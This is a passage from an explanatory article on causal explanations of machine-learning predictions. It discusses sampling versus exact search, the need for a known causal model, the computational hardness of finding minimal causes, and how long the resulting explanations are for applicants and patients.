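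Sampling also makes larger models manageable. In one benchmark, an exact search with a one-hour limit failed at 17 variables, while sampling still identified causes correctly 85% of the time at 89 variables. But random draws can easily miss a cause that shows up only with one rare combination of fixed variables. The scores also depend on the distributions the user chooses for the draws.

### Where the causal model comes from

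All of these results for dependent inputs assume that the causal model is known. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of it and says that such models are notoriously hard to obtain. Strobel and colleagues take it as given. In the SNAP study, the researchers had the unusual advantage of taking the equations from the regulations, and even then they left out deductions, state waivers and special households. Urbaniak and colleagues need a model that can simulate what would have happened to an individual, and they acknowledge that many mechanisms can fit the same data.

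People who only want to explain how a program responds to the numbers entered can avoid the problem, because those numbers do not affect one another. The causal theory then adds little to the logical approach. It adds most when an explanation has to guide action or assign blame, but these uses require someone to supply equations that the program does not contain.

The second difficulty is that searching for these explanations is computationally hard. Kelly and Chockler prove that even the versions for image classifiers, which treat pixels as independent, are co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For models with dependent inputs, the general problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. The available tools therefore make compromises: ReX does not guarantee a minimal set, sampling can miss causes, and the exact algorithm handles only a few dozen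 yes-or-no inputs.

In the random models of Strobel and colleagues, 69% of the completed runs had more than one minimal cause and 30% had at least 15. A method that returns many answers can still explain a prediction, because the number of answers depends partly on the model. If either of two tyres is enough for the label "bus", reporting only one would mislead an engineer who plans to retrain the network. An auditor likewise needs to know every cause of a refusal.

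Applicants and patients need shorter explanations, and the set K offers a principled way to provide them. Ruling out settings that the listener knows to be false can shorten an explanation, as it did for the fire, but not always enough. About 40% of the causes in those random models contained more than eight features, which is too many for most people to use as a reason.
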